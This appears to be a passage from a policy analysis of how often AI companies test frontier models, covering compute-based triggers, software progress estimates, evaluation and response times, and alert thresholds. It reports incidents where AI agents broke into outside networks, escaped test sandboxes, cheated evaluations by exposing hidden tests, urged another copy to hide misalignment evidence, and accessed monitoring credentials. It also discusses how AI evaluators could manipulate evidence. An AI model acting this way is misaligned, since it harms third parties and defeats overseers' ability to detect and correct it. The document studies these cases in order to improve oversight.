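### Counting raw compute

A growth trigger depends on how growth is measured, and the simplest measure is raw training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models regulators should look at, because developers can count it, know it early, and prove it to outsiders. Compute is less suitable for deciding when to test again, because in a software intelligence explosion the improvements would come from better methods on the same chips.

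In Anthropic's example, raw compute triples each year, so it takes about 15 months to quadruple, while effective compute grows 16-fold. If software progress speeds up until overall progress is twice as fast, raw compute still takes 15 months to quadruple, but effective compute grows 256-fold in that time. At ten times the speed, it grows about a trillionfold. If the company stopped enlarging its training runs, it would never reach the fourfold trigger.

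Something like this has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its earlier model GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A trigger based on raw compute would have registered a decrease. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and it thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A trigger based on that total might have registered the growth, but it would also have counted experiments that produced nothing useful.

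Training compute used to be a better guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, the main training run, once took 90–99% of a model's training compute, and that more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute.

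A user can also get more from a model by letting it think for longer, up to the point where extra thinking stops helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models on a test of difficult science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute could match the other's score by producing about 14 times as much text while it worked. A company can therefore raise its models' performance without training anything, and measurements of training compute won't reflect the gain.

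### What effective compute leaves out

Effective compute should solve this problem, but developers have to infer it from a model's performance, and their estimate depends on which measure of performance they use.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic proposed tracking measures such as cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Thomas Larsen points out in an Alignment Forum post that this score misses some important gains. Letting a model reason step by step, or giving it better surrounding software, can make it much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

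Gains from post-training and elicitation can be large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as about as big an improvement, on some benchmarks, as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI has also estimated the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold in effective compute on science and mathematics tests. That gain is larger than a sixfold buffer, and a measure based on pre-training would have missed it.

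Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training but measured later gains only by the months that had passed. Its growth trigger would therefore come sooner if gains from new training runs sped up, but post-training improvements would stay on a six-month schedule however fast they came. That is a serious weakness in a fast intelligence explosion, when a hurried company would probably pursue post-training improvements first. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements had been worth a threefold gain each year. Six months of them would then bring a 1.7-fold gain at the normal rate, a 3-fold gain at double the rate, and a 243-fold gain at ten times the rate.

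Larsen also objects that companies don't say what they are comparing their models with. Effective compute only has a value relative to some older method, at some scale, on some test. Anthropic named a test but not the older method or the scale. OpenAI's draft framework called for evaluations after every doubling of effective compute without defining the term. The choice of comparison matters because an LSTM, an older type of neural network, might stop improving on a test however much compute it gets. A Transformer could then appear to be a million times more efficient than the LSTM even if the real difference in ability was small.

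Small experiments can also underestimate an efficiency gain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes experiments from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of different sizes. With about 10¹⁵ calculations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and with 30 times as much compute it was 26 times as efficient. A company that measured the gain at the smaller scale and applied it to the larger run would miss a factor of about 4.1, which is enough by itself to set off a fourfold trigger. The paper attributes 72% of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Most improvements are smaller and depend less on scale, so an error this large should be rare.

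Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a milder example from 2024. Anthropic said the model improved on its previous best but had not reached the fourfold increase that triggers a full evaluation, even though its performance on one set of agentic tasks had nearly doubled. That may have been correct by Anthropic's measure, but it suggests that the abilities that matter for automating research can improve a lot before a model reaches the fourfold trigger.

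Larsen proposes using test scores directly. A company could run a simple benchmark often and carry out a full evaluation whenever the score rises by five percentage points. This is clearer, and it covers improvements from any source. A company could game it by making its model do badly on the benchmark, but Larsen replies that effective compute can be gamed the same way, since it also depends on a benchmark. A bigger practical problem is that models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. A model that scores 97% can't gain another five points, so the company would have to keep replacing the test and deciding how gains on the new one compare with gains on the old.

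There is no agreed alternative. METR (2026) reviewed metrics that compare how AI agents' and humans' scores rise as they use more money, time or computation on a task, but generally did not recommend which to use. These comparisons are useful because an agent may beat people on a small budget and lose to them on a large one, but a company needs a single number to schedule its tests.

### How fast is software improving?

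Even with an agreed measure, a company can't tell how long its buffer will last without knowing how fast software is improving. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gathers published estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. The error bars on these estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

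One common method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute, and measures how quickly that amount falls. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so a single pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that rate implies that efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. It avoids such outliers but depends on doubtful assumptions, such as that every company has equally good software at any given date.

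*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that look more consistent than this, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and *The Price of Progress* (2025). All three imply that the required computation halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is less meaningful than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* uses the price of running finished models, whereas Epoch AI's figure is about training them.

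At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly compute requirements fall for a capability that some model has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs and methods, so catch-up progress is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's LLaMA models and obtained a factor of five or eight, depending on whether it compared the models' capabilities or the quality of their algorithms.

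The table shows what each estimate would mean for a sixfold buffer if raw compute also triples every year.

| Source | Software gain per year | Range | Time to cross a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | – | 9.8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capabilities | 5× | 2–10× | 7.9 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, algorithms | 8× | 6–10× | 6.8 months |
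| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 6.3 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60× | – | 4.1 months |

Because growth compounds, the time a sixfold buffer lasts varies much less than the yearly gains. It still varies enough to decide whether a six-month schedule works. The buffer lasts a year at the low end of Ho's range and 4.3 months at the high end. At his best guess, a six-month interval leaves about ten days for testing and response, even without an intelligence explosion.

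Some of this uncertainty would cancel out if a company measured its buffer and its speed in the same way. A method that makes progress look twice as fast also makes the distance to the dangerous level look twice as long, so the number of months stays the same. The errors matter when a company estimates its buffer from one set of tests and its speed from another set or from published averages. They would also matter if the speed suddenly changed, because a company that can't say whether software normally improves threefold or tenfold a year will be slow to notice that the rate has doubled.

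### When present intervals are enough

Most of the fixed intervals now in force for reports on frontier models are three to six months. The next table shows the smallest buffer that would guarantee a timely response if companies tested that often. It assumes that testing and response together take either two months, which is an invented figure, or one week, which represents a company that has prepared everything in advance.

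| Interval between tests | Testing and response | Baseline speed | Double speed | Ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4.3× | 19× | 2.3 million× |
| 6 months | 1 week | 3.1× | 9.8× | 90,000× |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.5× | 6.2× | 9,500× |
| 3 months | 1 week | 1.8× | 3.3× | 370× |
| None (constant testing) | 2 months | 1.4× | 2.1× | 39× |

At the baseline speed, all these schedules work with a buffer of less than fivefold. At double the speed, a company that tested every three months would need only slightly more than the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. At ten times the speed, testing every three or six months would require the alarm to go off while models were still years of ordinary progress away from the danger. Even constant testing would require a 39-fold buffer at that speed if testing and response took two months.

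Present intervals are therefore adequate if progress stays within about twice the baseline, and there are reasonable arguments that it might. Ho suspects that much of what looks like software progress comes from applying a few methods at ever-larger scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to keep up the pace, and raw compute would be a better warning sign than it appears. He leans against a runaway explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year, which would be more than five times the baseline speed. Another report listed by Epoch AI argues that the pace could also be capped by how hard it is to divide and recombine the work of millions of AI researchers.

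A wide buffer can make up for a long interval between evaluations, as long as people will act when a model reaches the alarm level. If a model has to master several simpler skills before it can do something dangerous, a company can create a wide buffer by setting the alarm at the first of those skills. Larsen warns that this may not always be possible, since a dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold step, with no sign of it in the smaller model.

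The most effective quick response is to stop improving the model, because the time needed for testing and response matters only while the model keeps improving. If a company froze its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute until it had finished testing and put any needed safeguards in place, a sixfold buffer would be enough at any speed. At ten times the baseline speed, with two months for each round of testing and response, the company would work for 23 days and then pause for two months. Its effective compute would still grow about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline on a logarithmic scale, so the pauses would slow progress less than it might seem.

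The freeze would have to cover the AI systems' own research as well as the training run. If the systems kept finding better methods during the two months, the company could apply them all on the day it resumed, and its models might jump by more than a factor of four before the next test could begin.

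## How long do testing and responding take, and can they be made faster?

A company that keeps a sixfold safety buffer and tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute has about two months to test and respond at the baseline speed of progress, and about a week at ten times that speed. In 2025 and 2026, automated tests could take days, but a large trial with human participants took almost eight months from its first session to publication. Companies have stopped risky work within a day, but the safeguards they wanted before restarting it have taken weeks or months.

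### From test to decision

Evaluation time, E, includes the time testers need to draw out the model's full ability, run the tests and compare the results with human performance. It also includes the time reviewers need to check the findings and executives need to decide what to do about them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish all this within about a month. Companies seldom publish how long each step took, but a few cases give a rough idea.

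Building tests adds nothing to E if a company can do it in advance. But a new kind of model may need new tests. While OpenAI staff were using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, it showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. In a fast intelligence explosion, a company might have to do this for every generation of models.

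The shortest known rounds of testing are also OpenAI's. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report of April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough and lacked resources.

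Spending six months testing each model would no longer be practical. OpenAI's recent generations have come about 130 days apart, so each round would still be running when the next model arrived. Better automation may explain part of the cut in testing time, since the framework OpenAI published that month relies on automated tests for frequent checks. But the testers described testing that was less thorough as well as faster. A company can always shorten E by testing less, but it then knows less about the model when it decides what to do.

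Outside review has taken about a month. By 29 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) had engaged METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine an incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August and covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. One week of model behaviour therefore took at least four weeks to review. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days of receiving it.

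Anthropic can make its decision before outside reviewers comment. Its experts draft the report and collect feedback, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the decision. Outside reviewers may get the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives it. This order saves time but lets the company act before anyone independent has checked its reasoning. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies. The policy sets no deadline for that approval.

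### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

A company can also finish a test without getting a usable answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

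The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest because of a scoring rule. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress.

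METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That judgement was sensible in June, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend, and a tester who relies on the trend when a measurement fails will be slow to notice.

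Better tasks would help, but a skilled person has to complete each one to establish how long it takes. An 11-hour task takes a day and a half of work, and a 270-hour task takes nearly seven working weeks, not counting failed attempts. The AI may finish the same task in an afternoon. Comparing AI with humans therefore takes longer as time horizons grow, although testers can reduce the delay by preparing long tasks before they need them.

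### A biology trial from start to finish

The best-documented slow evaluation, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

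The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

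This uncertainty arose mainly because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest larger pilot studies or a longer trial next time, either of which would lengthen E further.

The laboratory work lasted eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Analysis, writing and clearance took up to 180 days, about three times as long as the experiment. A company with early access to the results could act on them before publication, so the delay before a decision could be shorter. The eight weeks in the laboratory are harder to cut. Hiring more participants would have made the results more precise but would not have shortened the experiment.

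Seven new models came out between the start of the trial and the publication of its findings, not counting Google's. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. After the final session, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Participants never used these five models, three of which were new generations by the three-point measure. From the start of the trial to publication, the top score among Anthropic's public models on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 12.5 points, or about ten months of progress at the recent average rate.

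Six days after the paper appeared, Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy and gave this problem as one reason for the change. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, "especially because the studies take long enough that more powerful models are available".

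An outdated trial still has some use because it shows how far high scores on written tests can overstate the help a novice gets in a laboratory. Testers can allow for that gap when they interpret a newer model's scores. However, Hong and colleagues caution that the trial does not give a worst case for later systems, because models and their tools are improving and people are getting better at using them.

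### Evidence that nobody had looked at

A company can't evaluate a warning sign until somebody notices it, and in 2026 several signs sat unnoticed in company records for weeks or months. They were discovered as breaches of other organisations' computers, but they were also evidence about capability, because in each case an AI system broke into a real network that nobody had asked it to attack.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates for one of them, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The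 agency noticed the email the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

The first 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. In 54 days, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 at the baseline speed of progress, which is within a sixfold buffer, and by a factor of about 26 at ten times that speed, which exceeds it.

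OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the later delay happened because the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI was still reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025. Some evidence may therefore have gone unread for almost a year.

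Anthropic's delay was longer, but its search was quick. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

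Three months passed before the search, which took two days. Anthropic had the records and could analyse them, but nobody had done so for this purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that tests run by outside partners were the largest gap.

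The Hugging Face attack itself came to light sooner, mainly because the victim caught it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found signs of an attack on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI realised the next day that the two were the same incident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys and learned that this had already been done. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails it uses for released products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but OpenAI had not applied them to the test.

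Continuous monitoring seems to have shortened these delays. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The Medicare warning took 83 days. This is one favourable case, described by the company itself, but the improvement is large enough to matter at any plausible speed of progress.

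### Stopping is quicker than fixing

If stopping the work is enough, the response time, R, can be very short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The target for R is therefore about an hour.

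This rule covers an AI system that is visibly doing something forbidden. A benchmark score that suggests a model may now be able to automate research is much harder to act on within an hour, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the people on call may not have the authority to halt a major project.

Building new safeguards takes much longer than stopping. The table lists the main 2026 cases for which the companies have published a duration or dates. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

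| Company | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Froze changes to its RL environments in April, to rebuild how it makes and checks them | About a month |
| Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring | Most teams finished by early summer |
| Anthropic | Halted cyber evaluations on 23 July | Running again, with new controls, by 31 August |
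| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk RL environments after the July incidents | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Paused RL for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Imposed stricter security on work with Astra, an unreleased model | Many workloads were still paused on 18 August, 11 days after it judged that Astra might have critical cyber abilities |

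These cases took roughly two weeks to two or three months, and both companies treated the work as urgent. OpenAI reports substantial engineering work, great cost and delays to its research. Anthropic put its security effort ahead of other projects, including research, and paused most new product features. The last section's buffer calculations used an invented figure of two months for testing and response together, which therefore looks about right and may be generous.

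Even so, a company can finish its response on time and still protect the wrong thing. Anthropic's spring programme strengthened the company's own systems but largely missed evaluations, and the first of the three breaches took place in April, while the work was under way.

Responding to a problem takes less work when it is detected early. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to please an imagined reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had caused the habit, and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model.

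Some safeguards need far more notice. Anthropic set out its third level of protection, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in September 2023 and activated it in May 2025. The company had 20 months to prepare, though it might have managed with less. A company working alone may never be able to reach the most demanding level of security, however much time it has. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

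### What can automation speed up?

Reading is the work that AI can speed up most. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in its July search. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 12 working years to read them, so Anthropic must have automated most of the work. OpenAI's retrospective search is bigger. Information Age reports that the company's models are helping it review about 50 petabytes of data. It says the search uses around 7,000 dedicated AI chips (GPUs) and costs more than $500,000 a day.

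AI systems can also attack other AI systems to find their weaknesses, work that now takes human testers a lot of time. OpenAI's automated system for this, GPT-Red, improves by playing against itself. Anthropic aims to develop a largely automated method that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them.

This gives some reason for optimism about a fast climb. If AI makes research ten times as fast, similar AI could also design, run and analyse tests much faster, so part of E would shrink along with the gaps between generations. The company would have to set aside enough chips for this. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company could spare that much, but in a race it would always have other uses for the chips.

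The rest of E would not shrink. Cells don't grow faster when AI designs the experiment, and a trial of human novices can go only as fast as the novices work. Board members need time to read a report and debate it. Suppose a round of testing takes 30 days, and AI can speed up the work that fills 20 of them. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the round takes 12 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the round takes ten days, which is longer than the week available at ten times the baseline speed.

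Automating one step can also overload the people responsible for the next. In spring 2026 Anthropic was creating RL environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, faster than its automated checks could vet them. A person had to decide about every environment the checks flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. As a result, Anthropic had to stop making changes for a month to catch up (the freeze in the table), even though its checks had grown over the years from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment.

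Companies could make some of the slow decisions in advance. OpenAI's one-hour target is possible only because the company had already settled who receives an alert and what happens if they remain unsure. A board could similarly agree which test result would stop a training run, so that its weeks of discussion happen before the result arrives. This works for dangers that people can describe beforehand. It would have helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the difficulty was deciding what the result was.

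### Can AI-run tests be trusted?

If AI systems do the testing, the evidence is only as reliable as those systems. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI has automated AI research, it might also be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and it might be very good at deception. Anthropic warns that much of the key evidence could then be suspect because AI systems may have manipulated it. The danger would be greatest in a software intelligence explosion, when a company would depend most on AI evaluators and have the least time to check them.

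Incidents from 2026 support this worry. METR reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, a model tried to tell another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reasoning about being tested. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents in that attack read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security-monitoring tool. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what its July incidents revealed.

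METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A clean result from an AI-run test could then mean either that the model is safe or that both it and the AI evaluating it are good at hiding misbehaviour.

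Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt very high standards of evidence and carefully analyse how AI might have tampered with that evidence, but it does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own. It does plan to keep complete logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and deliberately try to fool its own auditing methods.

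Companies can also look for evidence that a model would find harder to fake. The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring inspects the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. OpenAI also avoids penalising a model for what it writes while reasoning, because penalties could teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic has the same policy, though it discovered in the spring that it had accidentally broken this policy in some training runs.

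Another way to check an automated evaluator is to run it on a model known to behave badly. Anthropic deliberately trained such a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. An evaluator that couldn't distinguish this model from the ordinary ones would be unfit for use. But passing this check shows only that the evaluator can catch a model that makes little effort to hide its bad behavior.

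All of these checks take up some of the time that automation saves. How much depends on the result. If an AI evaluator reports that a model has broken into a real company, a person can confirm it in minutes by reading the transcript, so it matters little whether the evaluator was trustworthy. If the evaluator reports that it found nothing in a hundred thousand transcripts, a person has to trust the whole search or repeat much of it. METR adds that testing a finished model before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

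Automation could therefore cut the time needed to confirm an alarm to hours, but a credible all-clear could still take weeks. How much that helps depends on what the company does in those weeks. If it keeps training until there is an alarm, its models will keep improving before anyone knows whether the absence of an alarm can be trusted.

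## Can safety buffers or signs of acceleration give earlier warning?

Even if a credible all-clear takes weeks, a company can gain time by setting its alarm at a lower level of capability or by watching for signs that progress is speeding up. A lower alarm level works only if someone can predict how much models will improve before the next test. Acceleration is harder to use as a warning, because a company needs months of data to confirm it and its models keep improving in the meantime. Some measures of research automation would change sooner, and a company could check them every week, but outsiders can see few of them.

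### How an alert threshold works

An alert threshold is a test result below the dangerous level, chosen to raise the alarm before the next scheduled assessment. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, models gain at most 5 points a month, and the next assessment is three months away. A model that scores below 65 today can't reach 80 by then, so 65 looks like a reasonable threshold. But a model at 64 could reach 79 just as the next assessment starts, which would leave the company a few days to test it and respond. If testing and response take two months, the threshold has to be 55. In general,

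alert threshold = dangerous level − fastest monthly gain × (T + E + R).

Google designs its alert thresholds to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Taken literally, thresholds designed this way cover only T, so Google would have to add a margin for E and R.

The threshold also depends on the speed of progress. If models start gaining 10 points a month, the threshold falls from 55 to 30. A model that scores 40 is then already past it, although the model has not changed. Google's framework lets the company adjust its thresholds and test more often when progress speeds up. Google may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also lets the company dismiss a warning.

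Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 but still called a precise buffer an aspirational goal. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from that time, accepted testing every six months for the time being. It argued that once models were closer to danger and progress was faster, knowing that a model had been outside the buffer at some point in the last six months would no longer be enough. It recommended that Anthropic then test the final model before deployment, though this would cause delays and tempt the company to rush.

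A threshold can also fail because the test misses an ability the model has. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that Google's 2025 framework made no allowance for these false negatives. If an assessment has a one-in-five chance of missing a model that has passed the threshold, a buffer with room for one assessment fails one time in five. A buffer with room for two fails one time in 25 if the misses are independent, but they may not be, because the same weakness in elicitation could spoil both assessments. Google's 2026 version lets the company set thresholds using expert assessments and other evidence as well as test results, which should catch some of these misses.

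Collman and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how often a company must test to catch every significant change. In their view, OpenAI's 2023 rule of testing after every doubling of effective compute amounted to hoping that a 1.5-fold increase could never give a model a dangerous ability.

### What the forecast has to assume

A buffer usually relies on precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three concern the quality of the tests: that testers have thought of every relevant danger, that their tasks measure the precursors, and that the testers draw out everything the model can do.

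The other four conditions determine whether the warning comes in time. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous ability, or a model could acquire that ability without triggering a warning. The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability, measured in compute, must be large enough for a test to take place between them. Developers must track everything that improves their models, including data and algorithms, and be able to make accurate forecasts from those inputs.

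Barnett and Thiergart think developers could track the inputs, provided they report them honestly. They are much more pessimistic about the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability. No method exists for predicting how wide the gap is, or whether there is one, since a single underlying improvement could produce both together. They would require developers to publish and justify all seven assumptions, and would halt development where the justification was inadequate. They say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version of this rule would probably stop frontier development today.

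Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about precursors seem less serious for automated research than for some other dangers, and they accept that some abilities arrive in a predictable order. A model has to write working code before it can run a research programme, and AI was helping researchers long before it could replace them. But a company can know the order without knowing whether the gap between one ability and the next will last two years or two months.

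### How predictable is the next model?

Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that forecasters had no track record of predicting capabilities from evaluations. The Epoch Capabilities Index scores given earlier allow a rough check of how well a simple trend would have predicted scores since then. The table below predicts the score of each new generation from Anthropic and OpenAI by adding 15 points a year to the previous generation's score.

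| From | To | Days between | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 186 | 150.7 | 149.6 | 1.1 too high |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 152.6 | 155.6 | 3.0 too low |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 124 | 160.7 | 161.0 | 0.3 too low |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | 126 | 155.2 | 153.8 | 1.4 too high |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 133 | 159.3 | 158.6 | 0.7 too high |

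The average error is 1.3 points, or about a month of progress. The largest is 3 points, or about 2.4 months, and came from Opus 4.6, which gained twice as much as the trend predicted. At ninefold growth a year, 2.4 months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.55. In the worst case, Anthropic's first schedule left room for effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 during testing and response, so one error of this size would have used up that margin.

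This check makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because it uses release dates that nobody knew in advance and a trend calculated partly from the same models. It also covers general capability, but companies set warning thresholds for particular skills, which may improve much less evenly.

Forecasts of speed have done worse. The August 2026 model by Lifland and colleagues gave almost no chance to the AI speed-up that they calculated in November. A company that had used the model to set its alert thresholds would have found them too high within three months.

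### From High to Critical in six months

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels give a real example of how long a buffer can last. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning before a model reaches Critical.

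OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3 Codex. It rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same level. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September after further tests, concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

D − W was therefore about six months. A company that needed two months to test and respond would have had to test at least every four months to be certain of catching the change. The true gap may have been shorter, because OpenAI applied the first High rating as a precaution, possibly before the model had reached that capability level.

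The 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models, and it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them. The time between the two levels therefore also gave OpenAI a chance to work out those safeguards before it would have to halt development.

### Using speed as the alarm

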